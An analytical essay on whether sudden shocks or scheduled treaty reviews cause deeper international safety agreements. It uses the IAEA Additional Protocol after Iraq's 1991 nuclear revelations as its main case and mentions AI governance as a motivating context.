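# Shocks and scheduled reviews as causes of deeper international safety agreements

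## What deepening means, and how a shock or a review could cause it

States use international safety agreements to limit shared dangers such as nuclear weapons or reactor accidents. These agreements often begin with light duties, and the question is whether they grow stricter only after something has gone wrong. The two standard examples suggest that they do. Governments widened the inspection powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, and they agreed on treaties about early warning and assistance within months of the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986.

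Many agreements, however, also contain a timetable for their own revision. The parties must meet every few years to examine how the agreement works, whether or not anything has happened. The parties to the ozone treaties have repeatedly tightened their limits at such meetings. Anyone drafting a new agreement needs to know whether scheduled reviews can produce stricter rules or only shocks can. If only shocks can, it makes sense to prepare a text and wait for one. If reviews can too, there is more reason to sign a modest agreement now and write the review dates into it. This choice is still open for artificial intelligence. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

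### Depth, and why it differs from size

Deepening is a change that makes an existing agreement demand more of its parties, through stronger duties, wider inspection or tighter limits. Recognising it requires a measure of depth, and the usual one comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Their ideal measure is the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Since nobody can observe perfect cooperation, they use a cruder measure, which is how far the treaty obliges states to depart from what they would have done without it. This also has to be estimated, either from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

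Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They reply that an orchestra also makes few mistakes if it plays only easy pieces. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones that require little beyond what they were already doing. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at roughly their existing number. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The later START agreement appeared deeper, with cuts of about 30 percent in the delivery vehicles it covered and 40 percent in warheads.

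Even there Downs and colleagues hesitate, because the comparison depended on the plans of a Soviet state that no longer existed. The same problem arises after every shock. A disaster may frighten governments into safer conduct that they would have adopted with or without a treaty, and a stricter text signed the next year may then do little more than record that conduct. A stricter limit is evidence of deepening only if someone can say what governments would have done without the treaty.

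Widening a treaty, which means adding members, is different from deepening it. A treaty that grows from fifty parties to a hundred and fifty with its text unchanged may well be more useful, but each party owes exactly what it owed before. Widening and deepening can also conflict. Downs and colleagues suggest that a group might leave out the states most likely to break the rules so that the remaining members can set and enforce a higher standard, and that this may explain why so many deep agreements are small. They say they do not know whether states really face that trade-off. Leaving states out is probably less practical in safety agreements than in trade agreements, since the state that would rather stay out is often the one whose conduct worries the others.

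Deeper treaties are also harder to enforce. The more a treaty restrains its parties, the more each could gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. The largest cut the states can sustain, even under a threat of endless retaliation, is about 37 percent. Anything that deepens a treaty must therefore overcome distrust as well as inattention, and alarm about a danger does not by itself make a rival more trustworthy.

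Better ways of checking compliance can help with this. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors in port could see these tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the new rule was more expensive for owners than the one they had been violating.

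A treaty can also deepen without a shock or a review. Downs and colleagues themselves argue that new technology, shifting prices, domestic political change and new ideas have together produced more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement. One of these may be the real reason a treaty tightens after an accident or at a review.

### The legal forms

States can deepen an agreement through several legal instruments, some much faster than others. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one, and it binds only the states that join it. The 1992 United Nations climate convention only encouraged its parties to stabilise their emissions, while the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set numerical limits for certain developed countries. The nuclear counterpart is the Additional Protocol, whose model text also dates from 1997. It builds on safeguards, the accounting and inspections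 that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The protocol gives the agency more information and access so that it can look for activity that a state has not declared.

An amendment changes the treaty's text. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, it binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification requires national approval, often by a parliament, and can take years. In the meantime, the old text binds some parties and the new text binds others. An adjustment, as under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, is faster because it binds every party without a new ratification. But it can only tighten limits already in the treaty, not create a new kind of duty.

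The quickest way to deepen an agreement is through a decision by a governing board, because no parliament has to vote on it. The IAEA's Board of Governors, for instance, can direct the agency's staff to use a power that the agency already holds but is not using. The board can do this only if the founding documents granted the power, and a state that dislikes the result may dispute that they did.

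The decision rule matters as much as the instrument. Under a consensus rule, any party can block a proposal, so it must satisfy even the most reluctant government. States can change such rules. Under the old world trade regime, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either side in a dispute could veto the panel's report. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule, and a report now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the stricter trade rules of that period without this change.

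### The shock route

A shock is a sudden event, either a revealed violation or a disaster, that shows that an existing agreement is inadequate or that a missing one is needed. It leads to a stricter treaty only if all of these steps happen before attention fades: the event draws attention, people who notice it revise their beliefs about the risk, opponents of stricter rules find their position harder to defend, someone has a proposal ready, and governments adopt it.

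The best-known account of why timing matters comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* dealt with domestic policy in the United States. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a recent survey of research in this tradition, describe his subject as policymaking under ambiguity, when people can reasonably think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics (the public mood, elections and the strength of organised interests). A policy window is a short period when a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable, so that a change that had been stuck can pass.

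The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses Kingdon's point that windows stay open only briefly. Most windows close with nothing done. In Kingdon's theory, the solution therefore usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent, because officials who start drafting after the event are likely to finish when the public and their own ministers have moved on.

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, made the closest study of the first step. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay attention to a problem and often press for a solution. The book sets out to explain why some of these events changed policy and others did not. Birkland (2018) finds Kingdon's original idea too loose because it counted a powerful symbol, or a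 policymaker's personal experience, alongside crises and disasters. Birkland prefers to keep the term for sudden events that nobody could predict.

Birkland is also wary of the idea that an event speeds up policy by making the problem less ambiguous. A disaster gives advocates of change better arguments, but the same accident can support both the view that the rules were too weak and the view that one operator was careless. A government that dislikes new rules will favour the second view. How much a belief shifts depends partly on who explains the event first and whether others find the explanation credible.

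All four of Birkland's types are disasters. A revealed violation works somewhat differently, because it may have injured nobody but still changes estimates of what another state is doing and how much the inspectors had been missing. In debates on AI, a "warning shot" is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. It resembles both disasters and revealed violations, since it involves some harm or near-harm and reveals something about what might follow.

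Governments may need a shock before they act on a danger that experts already knew about. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) argues that Kingdon's scheme has trouble explaining why many policies stay the same for so long when so many things could disturb them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation in 1993. They argued that there is often a "policy monopoly", a settled arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. For example, a proposal for international duties gets little consideration as long as a country's nuclear establishment can define reactor safety as a technical matter for national engineers, but a shock may break that arrangement.

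Wilkinson and colleagues write that crisis conditions "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". Weaker vetoes matter most for treaties. Before a crisis, a government can block a proposal with almost no political consequences, because few people know the proposal exists. Afterwards, it has to explain the refusal to its own public and to neighbours who may have suffered. Wilkinson and colleagues also caution that crises have often produced some kind of governance but not reliably good governance, and that the result depends heavily on preparation. They base this on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, all events that everyone remembers. Accidents that frightened people for a month and changed nothing are much harder to find, so anyone who builds a theory on the famous cases will overestimate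 the power of shocks.

*Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 turn towards dealing with Myanmar's military rulers, argues that windows for policy change may be small as well as large, and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest. That case involved only one government, while a treaty needs windows to be open in several countries at the same time, for long enough to agree on a text. An accident that dominates the news in one country for a year may get little attention in another.

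### The review route

A scheduled review is a meeting or assessment that an agreement requires at set intervals, whatever has happened since the last one. In weapons treaties it is usually a review conference, where all parties meet to examine how the treaty is working, normally every five years. This route to a deeper agreement is shorter than the one that starts with a shock: the date arrives, the parties bring what they have learned, a meeting with power to decide considers it, and they adopt a change. The fixed date replaces alarm as the reason to act, so officials must prepare a position even if no minister has thought about the subject for years.

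The weak point of a scheduled review is the meeting's power to decide. If the meeting can only recommend, states must still amend the agreement and ratify the changes before its conclusions take effect, so the schedule guarantees only a discussion. Under a consensus rule, even that discussion may end without a result.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, sets fixed dates of both kinds. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Article VIII provides for review conferences every five years, while Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. Only the twenty-five-year conference had to make a choice.

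The political scientist Barbara Koremenos offers an explanation for why states write such dates into a treaty instead of making it permanent. Her article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007, *International Law and International Relations*) assumes that the parties learn an agreement's effects only by living with it. Two states know the total gain that cooperation will bring, but not how it will be divided between them. The article's example is a joint research venture worth $25 billion, in which each side invests the same amount and expects to gain $12.5 billion. After some years, it may turn out that one country's industry profits far more from the results than the other's.

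The states can choose between one long agreement and a short one followed by renegotiation. Renegotiating takes time and money, but it lets them correct an uneven split. In the research venture, the state that has profited more pays a larger share of the next round. Both states are averse to risk, so the prospect of a correction makes the agreement more attractive to each of them before either knows which will profit more. Some agreements that would have failed because states feared an unfair outcome can then go ahead.

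The model predicts that the less certain the division of gains, the more the states will want a limited term and a renegotiation. It also predicts that noise, Koremenos's term for variation in outcomes that has nothing to do with the agreement, has the opposite effect. A state whose economy grows by 5 percent in a year cannot easily tell how much of that growth came from the research venture and how much from a good harvest. The more noise there is, the less a state learns in a given period, and the less reason it has to meet and act on what it has learned. In a version of the model with many periods, more noise means that the parties should wait longer before they reopen the terms.

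Koremenos found this pattern in the making of the NPT. As late as 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. States without nuclear weapons were unsure what they would be giving up, because they did not know whether the nuclear powers would disarm, whether inspections would burden their civil industries, or which of their neighbours would join. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, objected that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity." The compromise was a trial period of twenty-five years, with the five-yearly reviews along the way. By 1985 experience had answered many of the economic worries, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Koremenos presents the case as a sign that the model is plausible, since a single treaty cannot test a prediction about how behaviour varies across treaties.

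The model only partly supports the idea that reviews cause deepening. In it, renegotiation restores the division of gains that the parties first expected, but does not make their duties stricter. The 1995 decision likewise extended the NPT without changing its text. For renegotiation to deepen an agreement, the parties must also learn something that makes a stricter agreement look better to all of them, for instance that inspections cost less than they had feared, or that a substitute for a banned substance works. Koremenos acknowledges that states may also be uncertain about the total gain, but leaves this out to keep the model simple. For safety agreements, uncertainty about the total gain is probably more important than uncertainty about how it will be divided.

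Noise is a problem for safety agreements too. If a treaty guards against a rare disaster, the parties learn very little from five years without one, because they would probably have had five quiet years anyway. At a review, they can still learn from things they observe often, such as inspection findings, minor faults, or the cost of compliance. If nobody collects this information, the delegates will know about as much as they did at the last meeting.

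States can also learn outside scheduled reviews. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, examined bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in another. They argue that states renegotiate when they learn what their commitments entail legally and politically, and they look in particular at the effect of arbitration. An arbitration claim is closer to a small shock than to a scheduled review, so the two routes are less separate in practice than in theory. New information does not always favor deeper commitments, since a government that has just lost an expensive case may want lighter duties as readily as clearer ones.

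A party that learns it has lost out may also want to leave. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model a bargain that favours one side, though neither side knows at the start which one, and either can leave at any time. A party stays while it thinks it may be the favoured one and quits once it is sufficiently convinced that it is not. Vague terms slow this discovery and so make the agreement last longer. Learning can therefore end the agreement, whereas in Koremenos's model the parties use what they learn to reach a better one. Much of the difference comes from Koremenos's assumptions that the parties can meet again to correct the split and that reneging carries a penalty. A review clause provides that meeting, which may lead to a stronger treaty or a walkout, depending on whether the side that has lost out can get terms worth staying for.

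### A window that closes

A small calculation shows how the two routes differ. All the numbers in it are invented.

A state must decide whether to accept new inspections, on itself and on its neighbours. They will cost it 40 units in money, disruption and lost secrecy. Their benefit is that they may expose a neighbour's hidden weapons programme in time. If such a programme exists and goes unnoticed, the state loses 1,000 units, and the new inspections raise the chance of catching it by 0.5. The state accepts if

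(chance of a hidden programme) × 1,000 × 0.5 > 40,

that is, if it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 8 percent.

In quiet times the state puts the chance at 2 percent. The benefit is then 10, far below the cost of 40, and the state refuses to sign. If inspectors then discover a secret programme elsewhere, the state raises its estimate to 20 percent, the benefit rises to 100, and the state is willing to sign. If the perceived benefit halves each year after that, it is still high enough after one year, at 50. After about 1.3 years it falls to 40, and the state is no longer willing to sign. After a little over three years it is back to 10.

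The length of the window depends on how much the proposal demands. With the same shock and the same rate of fading, inspections that cost 20 would remain acceptable for about 2.3 years, and inspections that cost 80 for only four months. More intrusive measures tend to cost more, which shortens the window, and to need longer negotiation. Under the consensus rule, if one state faces a cost of 40 and another a cost of 80, they can agree only during the second state's four months. Even if newspapers called it a wake-up call, a shock that raised the estimate only from 2 to 6 percent would open no window for either state, since the benefit would reach only 30.

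The steady halving is the weakest assumption. A hidden programme does not become less likely because the public has lost interest, and a perfectly rational government would not lower its estimate for that reason. But leaders give the estimate less weight as other business takes up their attention and opponents of inspection regain confidence. The speed of this decline can be changed. If a permanent staff keeps presenting the evidence to governments, and the benefit halves every five years instead of every year, the original window lasts more than six and a half years.

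A review can change the cost side of the same calculation. Suppose there has been no shock and the state still puts the chance at 2 percent, for a benefit of 10. Five years of trial inspections at a few sites then show that the true cost is 8, because inspectors did not leak commercial secrets and factories did not have to stop work. The state now accepts without a shock, and it has no particular deadline, since knowledge of what inspections cost does not fade as alarm does. If the trial had lowered the estimated cost only to 20, the state would still refuse in quiet times, but the next shock would open a window of 2.3 years instead of 1.3. The review would then have contributed much to any agreement reached in that window, though people would probably attribute the agreement to the shock.

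If the shock route works roughly this way, it should favour texts that governments can finish quickly. In the example, governments perceive a benefit of about 75 from a text ready in five months, but 12.5 from one that takes three years. Likely candidates include duties to notify and to assist, and an incident channel, which is an agreed line of communication through which governments tell each other of dangerous events. These impose little burden, reveal little, and leave each state's own programmes alone. A board can also make a decision under existing powers before the perceived benefit fades. Wider inspection and firm limits take longer to draft and usually need national ratification as well, so a shock may start work on them but is unlikely to sustain it to the end. The later years need some other support, such as a secretariat with a mandate to keep drafting, a further meeting already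 on the calendar, or an important state that keeps pressing after the others have lost interest.

If scheduled reviews cause deepening, agreements should change on the scheduled dates in years when nothing alarming has happened, and the changes should follow new knowledge about costs or remedies. Reviews should fail to deepen an agreement where the meeting lacks the power to decide, or where one party can block a decision and lose nothing by doing so.

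## A revealed violation: Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

The Board approved the Additional Protocol's model text in May 1997, nearly six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the summer of 1991. The discovery explains much of what happened in between, but that is a long time for alarm to last. If the alarm had halved every year, as in the example above, less than a fiftieth of it would have remained by May 1997.

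### What safeguards covered before 1991

The NPT, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty left the details to the IAEA, whose members negotiated a model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes the model as a compromise between governments that disagreed about how closely inspectors should look.

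A state's declaration is correct if everything it lists is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The model agreement gave the IAEA the right and the duty to check both, but its detailed procedures dealt almost entirely with correctness. On a routine visit, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", places inside declared facilities that the IAEA and the state had agreed on in advance. They measured the declared material there well enough that no state made a significant diversion from declared stocks.

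Much of the nuclear industry lay outside these procedures. Most of them applied only once uranium was pure enough to become fuel or to go into an enrichment plant, so the agency learned little about mines and ore. States did not have to report research or manufacturing that used no nuclear material, such as building and testing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Exporters did not have to report the equipment they sold. A state did not have to give the agency a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could build most of an enrichment plant in secret without breaking its agreement.

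The agency did have a stronger power, the special inspection, for cases where its normal information was inadequate. If a state refused, the Board could demand access and then go to the UN Security Council. Governments came to see special inspections as a hostile step that required compelling evidence. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, requested by a new Romanian government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that members tacitly assumed that national intelligence services would spot a hidden programme and report it. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases, but none gave the agency evidence of where the programme was.

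In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American national laboratory, former inspectors recall that under these rules they could enter only four places at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre: two reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel fabrication plant. The site had hundreds of buildings. Israel bombed a reactor under construction there in 1981 because it believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq then surrounded the complex with an earth bank at least 30 metres high, which also hid much of the site from inspectors. The bombing caused public alarm about Tuwaitha ten years before the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, but the inspection rules did not change in that time.

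### What the inspectors found

The discovery depended on a military defeat. In April 1991 the Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did. Thorne (1992), who led one of the missions that followed, describes them in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The first team of 35 people arrived in mid-May. At Tuwaitha they found bombed buildings that someone had since stripped of equipment, with rubble from elsewhere spread around to cover the traces. Iraq said that the Tarmiya site made transformers, but its electricity supply was much too large for that.

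Experts who had worked on the American wartime bomb project recognised the layout of Tarmiya from the team's photographs. It was a plant for calutrons, which use very large magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. In late June a second team went to find the magnets. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of one military camp until the equipment had gone. A few days later the team arrived unannounced at the gate of another camp, where two members climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Their colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

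On 7 July Iraq declared that it had worked on three methods of enrichment and on separating plutonium. It admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, according to Thorne, it had never reported. Thorne's total includes imports from Niger and Portugal, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its ore concentrate from those countries. Both accounts describe undisclosed production inside Iraq. In September another inspection team seized papers from two buildings in Baghdad and spent several days in a car park because Iraqi officials would not let it leave with them. One of the papers was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core.

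Some of this plainly violated Iraq's agreement. Iraqi scientists had secretly separated plutonium, converted uranium and run calutrons in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered. Other parts of the programme may have broken no reporting rule. Several large plants were still under construction, and Iraq did not yet have to disclose them. A factory that made centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material. Iraq had also produced more than 100 tonnes of its own ore concentrate, but under the agreement the agency received no information about the location or amount of material at that stage of processing.

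India and Pakistan told the Board that the agency should enforce the existing system better instead of adding to it. But stricter enforcement would not have revealed a factory that Iraq had no duty to declare. The evidence pointed to particular gaps in the text, and reformers could draft a remedy for each.

### Measures the Board could take at once

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, began pressing for stronger inspections in 1991. The agency's staff (the secretariat) started with measures that needed no new treaty and sent the Board a first set of proposals that November. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections and obtain access to additional locations, but said it expected such inspections only on "rare occasions". The Board did not mention information from national intelligence services, which Blix had wanted to use, and Germany and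 Belgium complained about the omission.

In the second step, which concerned the 180-day rule, the Board called on states to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, and to supply more detail as the work advanced. Several governments had doubted whether early plans would contain anything useful, and Brazil and Argentina suggested reporting in stages as a compromise. Rosenthal and colleagues consider this change the most important of the quick improvements, but it required each state to adjust the technical arrangements attached to its agreement.

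The third measure took longer and was scaled back in the process. In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that states report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that exported equipment had arrived and that the buyer was using it as declared. Canada, Russia and the United States doubted that the checks would be worth the money. Japan objected that the equipment rules would require significant changes to national law. Many developing countries disliked the proposed equipment list because it came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that did not include them. Blix asked the Board what burdens its members would accept for confidence that states were keeping their promises.

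The Board responded in early 1993 with a voluntary reporting scheme. States that joined would report both exports and imports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment, and the agency gained no new inspection rights. By then, less than two years after the first inspection team reached Baghdad, the Board had adopted the measures it could adopt quickly. If the reforms had stopped there, the episode would look very much like a short policy window that produced two useful decisions under existing powers, a weak voluntary scheme and no new legal duties.

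### North Korea and South Africa

Two other countries kept the Board's attention on whether states' declarations were complete. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Inspectors analysed particles wiped from surfaces in the plant and found signs of several operations. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two disguised structures that looked like waste stores. When the secretariat showed the images to the Board, its members reacted with something close to stunned silence, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

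Blix asked for a special inspection of the two structures in 1993, and North Korea refused. The Board demanded access within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, so the Board reported it to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. Negotiations with the United States eventually produced a freeze on the main nuclear site. North Korea had shown that a determined government could refuse special inspections, the agency's strongest existing power, only a year after the Board had reaffirmed that power.

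Inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration with the rights they already had, so the case did not point straight to a new protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues note that this was probably easier because the suspect activities were at or next to declared facilities. The case did establish two practices that had been in doubt. The agency had used environmental sampling, the search for tiny traces of nuclear work on surfaces or in the surroundings, in an ordinary safeguards case, and the Board had accepted evidence from a national intelligence service, which it had declined to mention in 1992.

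South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards, and the IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to verify that its declaration was complete. Inspectors investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, covered by a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. Questions about the shaft, another abandoned facility and some gaps in the accounts contributed to the government's decision to disclose its weapons programme. In 1993 it announced that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

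South Africa then let inspectors go to any relevant location and interview former staff, and the inspectors found no sign that its inventory was incomplete. This was more like the trial inspections in the earlier calculation than the shock of Iraq, because it gave governments experience of what wide access could achieve, including for the inspected state, which gained a credible clean record. But South Africa had already given up its bombs, so other governments could not learn from its experience what a state with secrets it still wanted to keep would lose by allowing such access.

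### Programme 93+2 and the need for new law

Work on the larger changes began with a standing group of outside safeguards experts who advised the Director General. In September 1992 Blix asked the group to re-examine the whole system, and he enlarged it from fourteen members to up to twenty. In its April 1993 report, the group recommended environmental sampling, much wider use of published and government information, and arrangements for visiting suspected undeclared sites. It also proposed that the agency offset the cost of looking harder for hidden plants by cutting some routine visits to declared ones.

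For the suspected sites, the group borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states had just finished negotiating and which gave inspectors more access than nuclear safeguards did. India thought the convention was too new to copy, and Mexico thought the treaty's legal framework did not apply. Germany worried that the agency would look like an international police force. Spain would not accept a large budget increase. Most Board members wanted to know what the ideas would cost and whether they were legal before going any further.

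The secretariat responded with Programme 93+2, which the Board welcomed in December 1993. Richard Hooper, who had taken part in fifteen inspections in Iraq and some in South Africa, managed the programme. He explains in the PNNL interviews that the name refers to the timetable. The NPT's twenty-five-year conference was due in April and May 1995, and the secretariat wanted to give the Board its final report before then. The programme assessed the cost of the existing system and tested new methods, including environmental sampling, which was tried in twelve countries.

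The report was ready in February 1995. In March, a few weeks before the NPT conference, the Board agreed that safeguards should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It endorsed the programme's general direction but did not decide on any particular measure. Governments wanted clearer definitions, and above all they wanted to know which measures the agency could already carry out and which required new legal authority.

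The Board could have tried to settle this by interpreting the old agreements broadly. The secretariat advised against it because each safeguards agreement was a contract between the agency and one state, and the agency could not reinterpret it alone. States could also volunteer for the extra measures, but they could later change their minds. Anything beyond the old agreements therefore needed a further legal instrument, which each state would have to accept individually.

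In May 1995 the secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 held measures that existing agreements already permitted, such as taking environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access. In June the Board took note of Blix's plan to start on these. Part 2 held measures that needed new authority, such as access to places with no declared nuclear material. This division let the agency make progress on the easier measures while governments argued about the rest, but it also put every disputed measure in the part that would take longer.

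A first draft of the protocol circulated in November 1995, and Blix submitted a formal draft in June 1996. The Board debated it for twelve hours over two days. The United States wanted to adopt the text at once, complaining that experts and governments had been examining these questions for more than five years. Almost everyone else preferred to negotiate. Of the 32 states that spoke, 28 raised the issue of universality, or whether the new duties would also apply to the nuclear powers and to states outside the NPT. Brazil suggested that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one.

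The Board gave the draft to a new committee, known as Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth the Board had created. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997 and argued about when inspectors could ask for extra access, how much notice they had to give, and how states could protect confidential information. The Board approved the result in May 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the committee's speed to the preceding five years of study and consultation, which had settled many of the issues or at least made everyone's objections familiar.

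### What the protocol added, and what states bargained away

According to an IAEA information sheet, the protocol lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at two or 24 hours' notice. At a site like Tuwaitha, they would no longer be limited to four buildings. States must also report on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and describe their nuclear research and development.

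The final text contains much of what the secretariat first wanted on access, and much less on trade in equipment.

| Subject | What the secretariat proposed | What the 1997 text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Other buildings on a declared site | Access to any location on the site (1995) | Access to every building |
| Uranium not yet pure enough for fuel | Reports on production and stocks, with verification (1992) | Information that starts at the mine |
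| Specialised nuclear equipment | Reports on exports, imports and production, with checks on delivery and use (1992) | Reports on exports and on some kinds of manufacturing, without systematic checks |
| Equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses | Reports on export licences and, where available, actual trade (1995) | No such items on either reporting list |
| Places elsewhere in the country | Access to locations of interest to the agency (1995) | Access to resolve a question or an inconsistency |

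Worries about cost and private industry led to most of the cuts. Brazil told the Board in 1995 that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred companies, most of whose work had nothing to do with nuclear power, and that inspectors might visit all of them. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to such firms. Rosenthal and colleagues are uneasy about such assurances because the Board had said much the same about special inspections, and a power becomes difficult to use when needed if everyone expects the agency not to use it.

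The removal of an explicit requirement to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses, is harder to reconcile with the idea that governments simply acted on the lessons of Iraq. Hooper recalls that much of the equipment behind Iraq's programme was dual-use, and concluded that the agency needed to watch what states were buying. The United States strongly supported reporting on such equipment. The secretariat first raised the subject in 1994 and included it in the draft of November 1995, but the explicit requirement was gone by June 1996. A plan to collect information about commercial and military premises near nuclear sites lasted only from late 1994 to May 1995.

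The dates also complicate the idea that alarm simply faded. Some of the most demanding proposals appeared three or four years after the discovery, once specialists had worked out how a state might build a bomb and what traces each step would leave. Governments had become no more willing to pay in the meantime. The shock had made it possible to ask for more information, but by the time the agency knew exactly what to ask for, ministries were again thinking about budgets and trade secrets.

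### How far the shock explains the result

It is hard to see how the process would have started without Iraq. The gaps had remained in the text for two decades, through every five-yearly NPT review since 1970. Within a year of the discovery of Iraq's programme, the Board had changed the rule on new plants and reaffirmed special inspections. The protocol's contents also closely follow the evidence from Iraq, even covering buildings next to declared facilities. France told the Board that events in Iraq might have gone differently if the agency had received reports on ore concentrate.

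Iraq alone does not explain why the work continued after 1993. The 1995 conference is the clearest sign that a scheduled review also contributed, since the secretariat planned its programme around the date and delivered a full set of proposals two months before it. PNNL's interviews do not explain why the date mattered so much to the secretariat. A likely reason is that governments deciding whether to make the NPT permanent would want to know whether its inspectors could detect another hidden programme like Iraq's.

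The conference's influence was limited, however, because it was a meeting of the treaty's parties, and the IAEA's Board had the power to approve a model protocol. The date passed with only a general endorsement in place, and the text took another two years. Earlier reviews on the same timetable had produced nothing similar. The deadline seems to have mattered in 1995 because the shock had left a lot of unfinished work that it could speed up. Without a deadline, though, the experts' recommendations might have circulated for years.

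Rosenthal and colleagues also call American leadership essential, including support from the White House. They cite Oliver Meier's account, in which President Clinton had to call Chancellor Kohl personally to overcome German resistance. They also credit Blix's steady engagement, the secretariat's technical work, and the readiness of cost-conscious governments to find common ground with those that wanted stronger inspections. Their history, which the US government paid for, may well overrate the American role. Still, the Board's records support the claim that the United States pushed throughout, though they also show that it did not get its way on dual-use equipment or on adopting the draft without a committee.

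All five nuclear powers eventually agreed to accept at least part of the protocol, a concession that Rosenthal and colleagues consider indispensable. The NPT does not require them to accept safeguards at all, and states such as Japan resented taking on new burdens that the nuclear powers would escape. The United States accepted all the protocol's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that could help reveal activities in states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers gave up little, since they were already known to have the bomb. But the concession weakened the complaint about unequal burdens, which had come up in almost every speech in June 1996. The discovery of Iraq's programme had not answered that complaint, and probably intensified it by prompting the new duties.

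Another condition was that Iraq had just lost a war and, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, could not influence the agency's deliberations. Most states caught cheating still have allies and can dispute the evidence or block a decision. The Security Council had also given inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, so within months they had magnets, documents and a confession. Few violations will be exposed so completely. The evidence suggests that the shock was necessary for the protocol but sufficient only for the modest measures of 1992 and 1993. A single case cannot prove this, and someone who gives more weight to American power could argue that Washington would have used North Korea to push for reform if the Iraqi case had never arisen.

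### Who has accepted the protocol

The protocol is voluntary, so each state brings it into force on its own date, if at all. According to the status list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), Australia was first, in December 1997. Most of the states that were European Union members at the time of signing followed together in April 2004. The United States had wanted the Board to adopt the text without further delay, but brought its own protocol into force only in January 2009. Iraq's protocol entered into force in October 2012.

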